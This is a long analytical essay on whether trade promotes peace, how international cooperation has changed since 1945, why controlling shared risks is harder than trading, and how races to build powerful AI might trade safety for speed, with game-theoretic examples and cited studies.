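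To show that trade causes peace, researchers need trade to rise for a reason unrelated to how well two governments get along. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arrival of jets and dedicated freighters, which made air transport cheaper worldwide from the 1960s but benefited some countries more than others. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article that one of the study's authors co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two examples. Goods going from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 kilometres by sea, through the Suez Canal and round to the Persian Gulf, but under 3,000 kilometres by direct flight. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to trade between them.

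Geography determines how much shorter the air route is than the sea route for each pair of countries. As flying became cheaper, pairs with a long detour by sea gained more trade than pairs without one. The researchers isolate this extra trade and test whether the pairs that gained it then had fewer conflicts. A war between two countries could not have changed the sea route between them or made flying cheaper, so reverse causation cannot produce the result. An old friendship between two governments cannot produce it either, unless friendships happen to deepen most where sea routes are roundabout.

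Using data for 1962 to 2014, Feng and her colleagues found that more trade reduced both the probability and the intensity of conflict. According to CSIS, doubling the trade between two countries lowered the probability of a militarised conflict by about 30 percent and made their governments less likely to regard each other as rivals. A separate test, based on the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace, which shortened flights between western Europe and east Asia, had the same result. In *The Ties that Bind*, Wesseler (2024) also used differences between air and sea distances and found that larger gains from trade brought governments closer politically.

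This is the best evidence that trade itself promotes peace, but aircraft carry people as well as goods. Soderlund (2020) studied the opening of Soviet airspace and found that trade rose because meeting in person became cheaper, and that it rose most for goods whose sale depends on personal contact. Cheap flights may therefore have reduced conflict partly through students, tourists and diplomats. A study based on air routes cannot easily separate their effect from that of the goods. The results also apply mainly to goods light and valuable enough to fly, and much less to oil, gas or grain.

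These results also conflict with Ito. The countries whose risk fell most because of trade include China, Myanmar and Thailand, which were authoritarian for all or much of the period. They may head the list only because their trade grew so much, but even then trade must have had some effect on their risk. An average over thousands of pairs of countries in half a century without a world war cannot show whether trade would restrain two great powers in a crisis over something that both consider vital. Europe last faced such a crisis with high levels of trade in 1914.

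### 1914

Trade per head grew by more than a third in every decade from 1881 to 1913, and Britain was Germany's best foreign customer. Yet within a week in the summer of 1914, Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

Jackson and Nei argue that trade was "not yet sufficient" to prevent the war. This may be true, but it tells us little unless someone can say beforehand how much trade would have been enough. They also point out that France and Russia were regaining strength relative to Germany and Austria-Hungary, which is the commitment problem from the example above. German generals expected Russia's army and railways to outgrow theirs within a few years, and some openly preferred to fight before that happened. To prevent war, the prospect of losing trade would have had to outweigh that fear. 1914 is less of a puzzle for Ito, because Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia all had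 emperors whom nobody could vote out.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that whether trade prevents war depends more on the trade leaders expect in the future than on the trade they have now. A state that depends on foreign goods has good reason to keep the peace as long as it expects to keep receiving them. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to seize what it needs while it still can. Germany imported much of its food and raw materials, and Copeland finds that its leaders worried that Britain, France and Russia would close their empires and markets to German trade. His clearest case is Japan, which attacked in 1941 after the United States had cut off its oil.

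In the earlier example, A would have lost trade worth 20 by going to war. If A expects to lose that trade anyway, the loss no longer counts against war, and its expected value from attacking rises from 210 to 230. Trade statistics for the year before would be unchanged.

Copeland can thus explain why similar levels of trade have gone with both peace and war. But nobody publishes statistics on expectations, so historians have to infer them from letters and minutes, already knowing what happened. Most governments at most times also include someone who is pessimistic about trade. In the German case, one could predict the same war from the fear of Russian railways, without considering markets. A measure of expectations recorded before the crises it was meant to predict would greatly strengthen Copeland's theory. Even without one, the theory offers a practical warning that announcing a plan to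 cut off a rival may raise the risk of war long before any trade is lost.

### When one side can cut the other off

Lost trade can be a side effect of war, but a government can also inflict it on purpose. Albert Hirschman wrote in 1945 that when one country needs a trading relationship more than its partner does, the partner can use this to make demands. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to connect where the others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out.

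International payments are their main example. Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium, and most large payments in dollars pass through American banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. The European Union barred sanctioned Iranian banks from the service in 2012 and several large Russian banks in 2022. Exporters began using the dollar without anyone coordinating them, and this gave the United States government a weapon that nobody had planned.

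China holds a similar position in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors and many weapons. According to VoxTalks Economics' *The Safety Paradox*, it has a near monopoly on mining, refining and magnet production. CSIS reports that China has tightened its export licences since 2023. American export controls on AI chips work on the same principle.

Leverage of this kind may sometimes replace war, since a state that can get its way by refusing a licence has less need to use force. Schneider cites a study of American sanctions which found that threats often worked but imposed sanctions frequently failed. Dependence can also protect an aggressor. Europe relied on Russian gas, and Russia invaded Ukraine regardless. Christie and Wigell (2024), in *The Economic Security Dilemma*, call the West's policy towards Russia before February 2022 a failed attempt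 at economic appeasement.

A government that notices its dependence will try to reduce it. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) estimate in *The Fragmentation Paradox* that thirty years of growing dependence on Chinese products and markets have made disputes with China more expensive for the United States. Buying less from China would therefore strengthen the American position in negotiations, but it would also make a dispute more likely to escalate, because both sides would have less reason to hold back.

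The effect of trade also depends on which goods are traded. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, notes that trade between the United States and China grew more than a hundredfold between 1980 and 2010, but their relations later got worse. Strategic goods, such as microchips, help a country build military power, while goods such as sneakers do not. Zeng argues that trade in strategic goods can let a weaker state catch up, which brings back the commitment problem. The stronger state fears that its rival will abandon today's bargain once it can, and the rising state may accept some years of lost trade in return for a lasting territorial gain.

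Zeng tested this with a measure of how well each state can turn its gains from trade into military strength. Strategic trade was associated with peace when the weaker state was bad at this, but the association faded as that state got better at it. The finding applies to pairs of states whose power is not too unequal. In the earlier example, such trade gives A more to lose from war but also speeds up B's rise. The second effect, which reflects the realist worry about relative gains, can cancel the first.

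### What peace between traders leaves open

These studies all measure disputes, wars or political alignment rather than joint action against a common danger, and there is little reason to expect trade to affect such action in the same way. Trade discourages attacks because an attack would destroy the trade. A government that neglects the safety of its laboratories destroys no trade, at least until something escapes, so its exporters have no reason to object and may well prefer lighter rules.

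Controlling a hazard usually requires more of a government than keeping the peace, which only requires it to refrain from an expensive war. The government has to restrict its own firms or soldiers, let other countries check that it has done so, and share the benefit with countries that did neither. Two states can trade peacefully for decades without ever attempting such controls.

Heavy trade can even make technology risks harder to control. If one state catches another cheating on a safety agreement, the obvious penalty short of force is to restrict trade, but this costs the punishing state more when the two trade heavily. The trade ties that discourage a government from fighting a major customer may also discourage it from accusing that customer of cheating. Peace still helps, because states that are at war, or expect to be, will rarely agree to give up a dangerous technology. But the statistics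 on trade and war provide almost no evidence on the second of the three questions, whether cooperation in exchange extends to the control of risks.

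## Whether international cooperation has grown since 1945

No single figure measures how much states cooperate. Trade, tariffs, treaties, membership in international organizations and wars each measure part of it, and by all of them states cooperated more in 2008 than in 1945. Since the 2008 financial crisis, these measures have moved in different directions.

### Trade and tariffs

Economic historians estimate that world imports and exports together equaled about 30 percent of world output in 1912, the high point before the First World War. Two world wars and the Depression wiped out the prewar gains. In an older World Bank series, which IndexMundi's *World* reproduces, the share rose from 25 percent in 1970 to 61 percent in 2008. It was 63 percent in 2022, the highest on record, according to Our World in Data's *In 2022, the sum of imports and exports across countries*. The share therefore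 barely changed between 2008 and 2022, and revisions between the two releases could account for the difference. Exports alone peaked at 31 percent of world output and have since fallen to about 29 percent, according to the World Bank's *Building Resilience in an Era of Structural Uncertainty* (2026).

World trade grew faster than the world economy in 2025, even though many observers had expected it to shrink when the United States raised its tariffs. The final figures in the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) show trade in goods and services growing by 4.7 percent, against 2.9 percent for world output. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026) had earlier put growth in goods trade alone at about 2.4 percent, below that of the world economy. DHL's *Globalization holds firm at a record level* (2026) gives two reasons for the growth that may not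 last: American importers rushed to buy before the tariffs rose, and products related to AI made up 42 percent of the growth in goods trade in the first three quarters. The WTO expects trade and output to grow at nearly the same rate in 2026.

Tariffs fell for decades because governments negotiated them down. The economists Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin estimate that tariffs averaged about 22 percent in 1947 among the main parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. By the end of the century, rich countries charged less than 5 percent.

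The United States has now reversed a good part of its earlier tariff cuts. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that the average American tariff rose from 2.5 percent in January 2025 to almost 23 percent briefly that April (정 2026, *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망*). In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the broadest duties, and the government replaced them under other laws. By late November the average was 11.4 percent, and duties planned for early 2027 would raise it to 13.9 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Why This Is a Terrible Time for New Tariffs*.

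Other estimates are lower because they are based on what Americans still import. Buyers avoid heavily taxed goods, so these estimates understate the barrier. The Tax Foundation divides the duties collected in 2025 by the value of goods imported and gets 7.7 percent, still the highest since 1947. Business Today's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4% On Latest Tariffs* (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch arrived at 7.4 percent in July 2026. Fitch's figure would have been 8.4 percent if Americans had kept buying the same mix of goods from the same countries as in 2024.

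Even by the lowest of these figures, the American tariff has roughly tripled. Yet AP's *Trump sticks with tariffs even as US voters turn against them* (2026) notes that tariffs among the major trading partners of the United States remain low. According to DHL, only 13 percent of the world's imports go to the United States. A nine-point increase on that share raises the average tariff on world trade by just over one point, as long as other countries keep their tariffs unchanged. In the early 1930s, country after country raised tariffs, and the value of world trade fell by about two thirds between 1929 and 1933, partly because prices collapsed.

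### Treaties and memberships

Governments usually deposit treaties meant for the whole world with the Secretary-General of the United Nations. *When Structures Become Shackles* (2014), by the legal scholars Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters, counts roughly 35 new treaties deposited this way in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but about 20 in the first decade of this century.

This slowdown is weaker evidence of decline than it looks, because the count misses the amendments and yearly decisions through which states can add to existing treaties, such as those on the law of the sea and climate. States have also moved much of their treaty-making to smaller groups. The World Economic Forum counts more than 370 regional trade agreements since 1995. States still make worldwide treaties too. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on pandemics,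 in October 65 states met in Hanoi to sign a convention against cybercrime, and in January 2026 a treaty to protect the high seas entered into force after two decades of negotiation.

Membership of international organisations grew greatly after 1945 and then levelled off. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has had 193 since 2011. Much of this increase came from decolonisation, which turned European colonies into states that could join. The number of organisations also grew, though decolonisation explains less of that growth. The Correlates of War project counted roughly a hundred organisations just after the war and more than three hundred by the 1990s, but the number has hardly grown since.

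### Armed conflicts

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts every armed conflict that involves at least one government and kills 25 or more people in battle in a year. There were about fifty in the early 1990s, after the Cold War ended, and about thirty in 2010. By 2024 the number had risen to 61, according to Sollenberg and Öberg (2025). Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives 65 for 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of these, the most since 1992, were wars, meaning conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year.

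Conflicts between states, which matter most here, rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, a record. They differ greatly in size. Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, 62 percent of battle deaths worldwide, while the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted a few days.

Battles, massacres and fighting between armed groups killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before. The toll was higher in 2022, at nearly 317,000 deaths, as Poleg's chart of the same data shows. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) nonetheless calls the 2025 toll the highest since 1994, the year of the genocide in Rwanda.

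The world has more than three times as many people as in 1950, so deaths per head are also a useful measure. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, puts battle deaths in 2025 at about 153,000, or nearly 2 per 100,000 people. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known advocate of the view that war has declined, gives rates of about 22 per 100,000 for 1950, during the Korean War, and about 0.5 for the first decade of this century. The risk of dying in battle has roughly quadrupled from that low point but is still less than a tenth of what it was in 1950.

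| Series | Earlier level | Turning point | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade as a share of world output | 25% in 1970 (IndexMundi) | Almost flat since 2008 | 63% in 2022 (Our World in Data) |
| Average US tariff, Yale estimate | 2.5% in January 2025 (정) | Rose steeply in 2025 | 11.4% in November 2026 (Hindustan Times) |
| New worldwide treaties per decade | About 35 from the 1950s to the 1990s (Pauwelyn and colleagues) | Fell after 2000 | About 20 in the 2000s (Pauwelyn and colleagues) |
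| Members of the United Nations | 51 in 1945 (UN) | Level since 2011 | 193 (UN) |
| Conflicts involving a state | About 30 in 2010 (UCDP) | Rising since 2010 | 65 in 2025 (Uppsala University) |
| Conflicts between states | 2 in 2023 (Uppsala University) | Doubled in both 2024 and 2025 | 8 in 2025 (Uppsala University) |
| Deaths in organised violence | 187,000 in 2024 (OPB) | Recent peak of 317,000 in 2022 (Poleg) | 244,600 in 2025 (Uppsala University) |

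International cooperation has grown since 1945, mostly before 2008. Since then, trade and membership in international organizations have stalled near their highest levels, and worldwide treaty-making has slowed. American tariffs and the number of armed conflicts have risen again after earlier declines. Both reversals are large by the standards of the period since 1945, but far smaller than the collapse in cooperation during the 1930s and 1940s.

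### Whether the long peace could be luck

The great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, and large wars between states have been rare since 1945. Scholars call this the long peace. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it had causes that might last, including trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing revulsion against war. But decades of peace can also occur by chance, just as a river that floods on average once in fifty years may go a century without flooding.

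In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, studied how often wars between states occur and how deadly they are. He used the Correlates of War list of 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003. A new war began about every two years, and the gaps between wars looked much as they would if the chance of war were the same every year. Death tolls were extremely unequal, and above about 7,000 deaths they followed a power law in which each doubling of the death toll left about 70 percent as many wars at least that deadly. Because the frequency falls this slowly, even enormous wars remain possible.

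Clauset built a model from these two patterns. In it, the chance of a new war is the same every year, and the size of each war is drawn from the same distribution. He used the model to simulate many alternative histories. Calm stretches like the one after 1945 were common in them, and so were periods as violent as the one from 1914 to 1939.

Clauset calls a war large if its battle deaths were in the top quarter, above about 27,000. There were 24 such wars in the 181 years, and only 5 began in the 64 years after 1939. A constant rate would give 8.5 in that time. By a rough calculation, if large wars arrive at random, the chance of 5 or fewer is about 15 percent, so the low count is somewhat unusual but could easily be due to chance.

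Clauset estimated that the postwar pattern, which includes a large war about every thirteen years, would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. After another century at the same pace, there would have been about 13 large wars against an expected 22, and chance alone would produce so few only about 3 percent of the time. The war in Ukraine fits the postwar pace, at which one or two large wars would be expected in the two decades after 2003.

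In *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012), Pinker had already answered a similar criticism by the statistician Nassim Taleb, saying that his book described a past decline and did not rule out a future great war. He also relies on facts that a list of wars by size leaves out. Since 1945, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war, and conquerors have almost stopped eliminating recognised states, which used to be common. Clauset counts deaths without adjusting for population, so a constant danger in his model means a falling risk per person as the world's population grows.

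Other statisticians, using nearly the same data, have found evidence that wars became less deadly, most probably from about 1950. In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård looked at the whole range of war sizes and allowed for a break at any date. Searching for the date of the break has an advantage over choosing a date just after the worst war in history, because almost any period would look peaceful compared with that war.

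Clauset shows that nobody can yet be confident the danger of a large war has fallen, but he does not show that it hasn't. If the danger had fallen in 1940 to half its average, one would expect about four large wars by 2003, but the count would have to be three or fewer to pass the usual 5 percent test. That would happen less than 40 percent of the time, so the test would probably miss a real halving of the risk. Anyone planning for the next few decades should take seriously the possibility that a very large war is as likely as it was in the nineteenth century.

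Even proof that war has declined since 1945 would not show how much of the decline was due to cooperation. Two governments may avoid war because each fears the other's nuclear weapons, without having agreed on anything.

### Two readings of the same years

The best case for optimism about the present is that international exchange has survived so much hostility. DHL, a shipping company with an interest in open borders, pays researchers at New York University to combine flows of trade, capital, information and people into one index. The index runs from 0 percent, meaning nothing flows across borders, to 100 percent, meaning borders and distance make no difference. It stood at 25 percent in 2025, matching its 2022 record. Traded goods travelled 5,010 kilometres on average, further than ever before, which is hard to reconcile with a retreat into regional blocs.

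The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, are the exception. According to DHL, trade between them fell from 3.6 percent of world trade in 2015 to 2.0 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Worldwide, only 4 to 6 percent of goods trade and cross-border investment has moved away from geopolitical rivals over the past decade.

The World Economic Forum's barometer, which combines 41 indicators, is weaker evidence for the optimists than it first appears. Its overall score has hardly changed in recent years, but many of the indicators do not measure cooperation in Keohane's sense, in which governments adjust their policies to one another. They include the price of lithium-ion batteries, the number of internet users and life expectancy, all of which can improve without any government consulting another.

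The indicators closest to deliberately built cooperation have fallen. The World Economic Forum reports that health aid, peacekeeping missions per conflict and Security Council resolutions per conflict were all more than 20 percent lower in 2024 than in 2019. The number of people serving in multilateral peace operations fell by more than 40 percent between 2015 and 2024. Foreign aid fell by about 11 percent in 2024 and was forecast to fall another 9 to 17 percent in 2025. Among the Forum's experts, 85 percent thought the world had become less cooperative in 2025.

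The United States has also been leaving organisations it helped to build. In January 2026 its withdrawal from the WHO took effect, and Donald Trump ordered the government to leave or stop funding 66 other bodies. These include the United Nations climate convention, under which states negotiate on emissions, and the scientific panel that advises them. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted only about 200 withdrawals from international organisations by all states between 1945 and 2014. The comparison is inexact, because many of the 66 are United Nations offices or commissions that have no members. The US withdrawal is still far larger than any other by a leading power since Germany and Japan left the League of Nations in 1933, though so far few countries have followed.

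### The number of agreements and their depth

Counting treaties or members gives a declaration of friendship the same weight as a ban on a weapon. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed a better measure, the depth of an agreement, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that only requires governments to continue their existing policies is shallow, however many sign it, and even perfect compliance with it is little evidence of cooperation.

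The WTO has more members than ever, at 166, but its system for settling disputes has weakened. Its most unusual feature used to be a court whose rulings members could not easily escape. If one member accused another of breaking the rules, a panel decided the case, and the loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven judges. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. Since December 2019, the body has had fewer than the three judges needed to hear an appeal. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined them.

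Regional agreements have partly made up for this. Trade agreements have increased in number and depth, and many recent ones cover investment, competition and product standards as well as tariffs. The European Union has integrated most deeply, with common laws, a court and, for most members, a common currency. But the United Kingdom, one of its largest members, left in 2020.

It is too early to judge the depth of the newest worldwide treaties. The pandemic agreement was still unratified in January 2026, so it bound no one. Neither it nor the cybercrime convention includes the United States.

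### Exchange and the control of risk

Optimists and pessimists disagree much less when exchange and the control of risk are counted separately. DHL measures exchange, which has stayed near its record high. The parts of the barometer that are falling mostly cover peacekeeping, health aid and other work that governments must organise and pay for, much of it to contain dangers.

Trade and international cooperation grew together for several decades. From 1990 to 2008, trade expanded faster than output, and governments created the WTO, banned chemical weapons and sent out more peacekeepers. Growing trade may have led governments to cooperate on controlling risk, but both trends could equally have resulted from the end of the Cold War, which opened markets and ended the superpowers' quarrel.

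The periods before and after fit that explanation better. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little in the 1960s, but in 1963 they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Since 2008 the world has traded as much as ever, while peacekeeping has shrunk and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads has lapsed. Wright could answer that governance merely lags behind exchange, as it often has before, but this lag would already have lasted most of two decades.

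## Why controlling a risk is harder than trading

Trade has held up since 2008, while efforts to contain dangers have shrunk. One likely reason is that states must take part in trade to benefit from it, but they benefit from risk control whether or not they contribute. Suppose the ten states from the warning system example can instead each inspect their own biological laboratories. Inspection costs a state 1 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. A state that inspects alone loses 0.7, but if all ten inspect, each gains 2.

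Suppose nine states already inspect their laboratories and the tenth is deciding whether to join them. It gains 2 if it joins and 2.7 if it doesn't. Four states acting together would cover their costs, but each would gain only 0.2, while each of the six that did nothing would gain 1.2.

A state that stays out of a trade gets none of its benefits. If opening its ports costs a state 1 and brings it goods worth 3, it gives up all 3 by keeping them closed. A seller can refuse to ship to a buyer who does not pay, but a country that prevents an epidemic cannot avoid also protecting neighbours that did nothing to help.

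This gets harder with more countries. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. If one goes back to polluting, the other can do the same, and the threat is believable because carrying it out saves money. When many countries share a good and some punish a cheat by withdrawing their own efforts, they mostly hurt each other. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, most of the others went ahead without it.

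Open trade can also undo part of the effort to control a risk. When a country restricts pollution, its industries' costs rise, so some production moves to countries without such limits, and pollution rises there.

### Five kinds of public good

Some global public goods are easier to supply than the one in the ten-state example. In his 2007 book *Why cooperate?*, Barrett divides global public goods into five types by what their supply depends on. Several of the examples below come from a list by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI.

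| Type | Supply depends on | Technology example | Does self-interest supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggregate effort** | The total of all states' efforts | Cutting emissions from power plants | Only in part |
| **Single best effort** | The state or group that does most | Deflecting an asteroid, inventing a vaccine | Often, if one rich state needs it |
| **Weakest link** | The state that does least | Securing nuclear materials | Often, if every state is able to do its part |
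| **Mutual restraint** | States not doing something | Ending nuclear tests | Seldom, if breaking ranks brings an advantage |
| **Coordination** | States doing the same thing | A common language for pilots and controllers | Usually |

The ten-state example is an aggregate-effort problem. States usually cut some pollution unasked, because the first cuts cost very little. Each state stops when the next cut would cost it more than it would gain, which is long before the point that would be best for all of them.

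The polio vaccines of Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin are a "single best effort", a good that one party can supply for everyone. An American charity paid for the research because Americans feared the disease, and the whole world now uses the result. Nobody had a comparable motive for diseases that afflict only poor countries. Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* that even where a country would gain by paying for everything, its leaders would rather have another country that can afford it pay instead.

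The eradication of smallpox depended on the weakest link, since one infected country could have spread the disease again. Barrett cites estimates that eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, while the whole campaign used $98 million in outside aid over about ten years. The United States could therefore have paid for all the aid itself and recovered the money within a year. Yet voluntary contributions were small, and according to its official history, the campaign only narrowly succeeded. Caparrós and Finus (2020) likewise report in *The Corona-Pandemic* that players in weakest-link experiments often fail to coordinate even when all are in the same position. When countries differ, some may also lack a reason to do their part.

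Coordination is the kind of cooperation most like trade. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 to match Spain, and Sweden did so in 1967 to match its neighbours. Neither needed a treaty or a threat, because a country that drives on the other side from its neighbours is itself worse off.

Mutual restraint can be hard even when it costs no money. A state that refrains from a nuclear test gives up whatever it could have learned, and it may want to be the only one that tests. AI Impacts notes that many countries have strong reasons to keep a nuclear deterrent despite the expense. Restraint also requires agreement about what is harmful. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, when many people do not think either practice is bad. A government that expects mostly benefits from AI could object to a pause on the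 same grounds.

Frontier AI involves several of these types of problem. Developing a safety technique would take only a single best effort if anyone could copy it and it made systems no slower or weaker. Guarding models would be a weakest-link problem if one stolen model were enough to help someone make a pathogen. Slowing development would require mutual restraint, the subject of most of the dispute about AI races.

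### Known and unknown thresholds

Some dangers begin only beyond a certain point, as when a fish stock falls too low to recover. Such a threshold can give states a selfish reason to cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game in groups of ten for real money.

Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, including the one who bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Each player also had a separate €20 that could not be spent on chips, so no one could lose their own money.

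The €15 loss turns this game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Without the loss, each player would do best to buy nothing, because even a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05. With it, each player ends up with €32.50 if all ten buy 15 chips, and €16 if nobody buys any. A player who expects the others to buy 135 chips in total should buy the last 15, since that costs €6 and prevents a loss of €15, but a player who expects the others to buy nothing should buy nothing too.

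Before buying chips, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. With the threshold fixed at 150, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold, so not knowing the size of the loss did not hinder cooperation.

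In another 20 groups, where the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Sixteen groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four faced a risk of at least 80 percent. All 20 suffered the loss. On average, these players proposed a target of about 167 chips, higher than players who knew the threshold, but their groups bought fewer than 80.

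The players had good reason to hold back. Once the cheap chips are gone, one more chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, plus the usual €0.05, so the buyer gets back only €0.20, but the group gets €2. If the threshold lay within a range of only ten chips, one more chip would lower the chance by ten points, and the buyer would get back more than €1. With these stakes, buying another chip pays for the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

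Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on both sides of that line, with ten groups for each range.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
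| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 condition still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the danger. The results for exactly 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they are not an independent replication. Still, a small change in what people know about a danger almost eliminated cooperation, at about the point the theory predicted.

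*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups do more to prevent harm when they know there is a threshold, even if they don't know where it is, than when the harm grows gradually.

States differ from these students in many ways. The students all had the same budget and the same prospects, they played for real only once, and no player gained from another's loss. They also knew that the disaster was real. The last 15 chips cost €5.25 after their small returns, so a player who doubts the disaster is real should buy them only if the chance that it is real exceeds 35 percent.

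Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe, and some experts think none ever will. Self-interest alone is therefore probably not enough to make countries cooperate on frontier AI today. Better measurement of dangerous capabilities could change that, but the uncertainty would have to become quite small first.

### A partner's gain as a threat

As far as anyone could tell, the students cared about their own winnings, but governments may also care about how much their rivals win. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state will turn down an agreement it would gain from if it fears that its partner will gain more and use the difference against it later. He wrote the value of an agreement to a state as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the gap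 between them matters to the state.

Suppose an agreement would bring one state 3 and its rival 5, and k is the weight the first state gives to the gap between those gains. If k is 0, the agreement is worth 3 to the first state. If k is 1, it is worth 1, and if k is 2, it is worth −1 and the state refuses.

This concern can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even though neither side's own payoffs change. In the earlier stag hunt, a player who goes for hares while the other waits for the stag gets 3, and the other gets 0. Under Grieco's formula, defecting alone is then worth 3 + 3k. When k is greater than two thirds, that is more than the 5 each player gets from hunting together, so each side would rather defect whatever the other does.

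Robert Powell, another political scientist, asked where k comes from. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he assumed that states care only about their own welfare and showed that they may still worry about gaps if a stronger rival could profit from attacking them. When war is so costly that no state would use its extra strength, the gap stops mattering and cooperation becomes possible. Duncan Snidal argued in the same year that relative gains matter most between two rivals and much less among many states.

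Cooperation on frontier AI looks difficult on both counts, because two powers dominate the technology and some people expect the winner to be able to use its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. It also cites others who think rivals would soon erase such a lead by spying, or could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures. If these sceptics are right, Powell's argument implies that governments have much less reason to worry about coming second.

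### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), combines rivalry with the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

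A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to a successful rival. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by x. These two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

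When μ is 2, a difference in capability can matter up to twice as much as giving up all precautions. The formulas then give the following risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

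More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in this case more teams do too. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety just enough to make overtaking unattractive to the runner-up. If enmity (e) is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about capabilities isn't aware of a close rival it has to beat.

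Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to about 0.5 percent with five.

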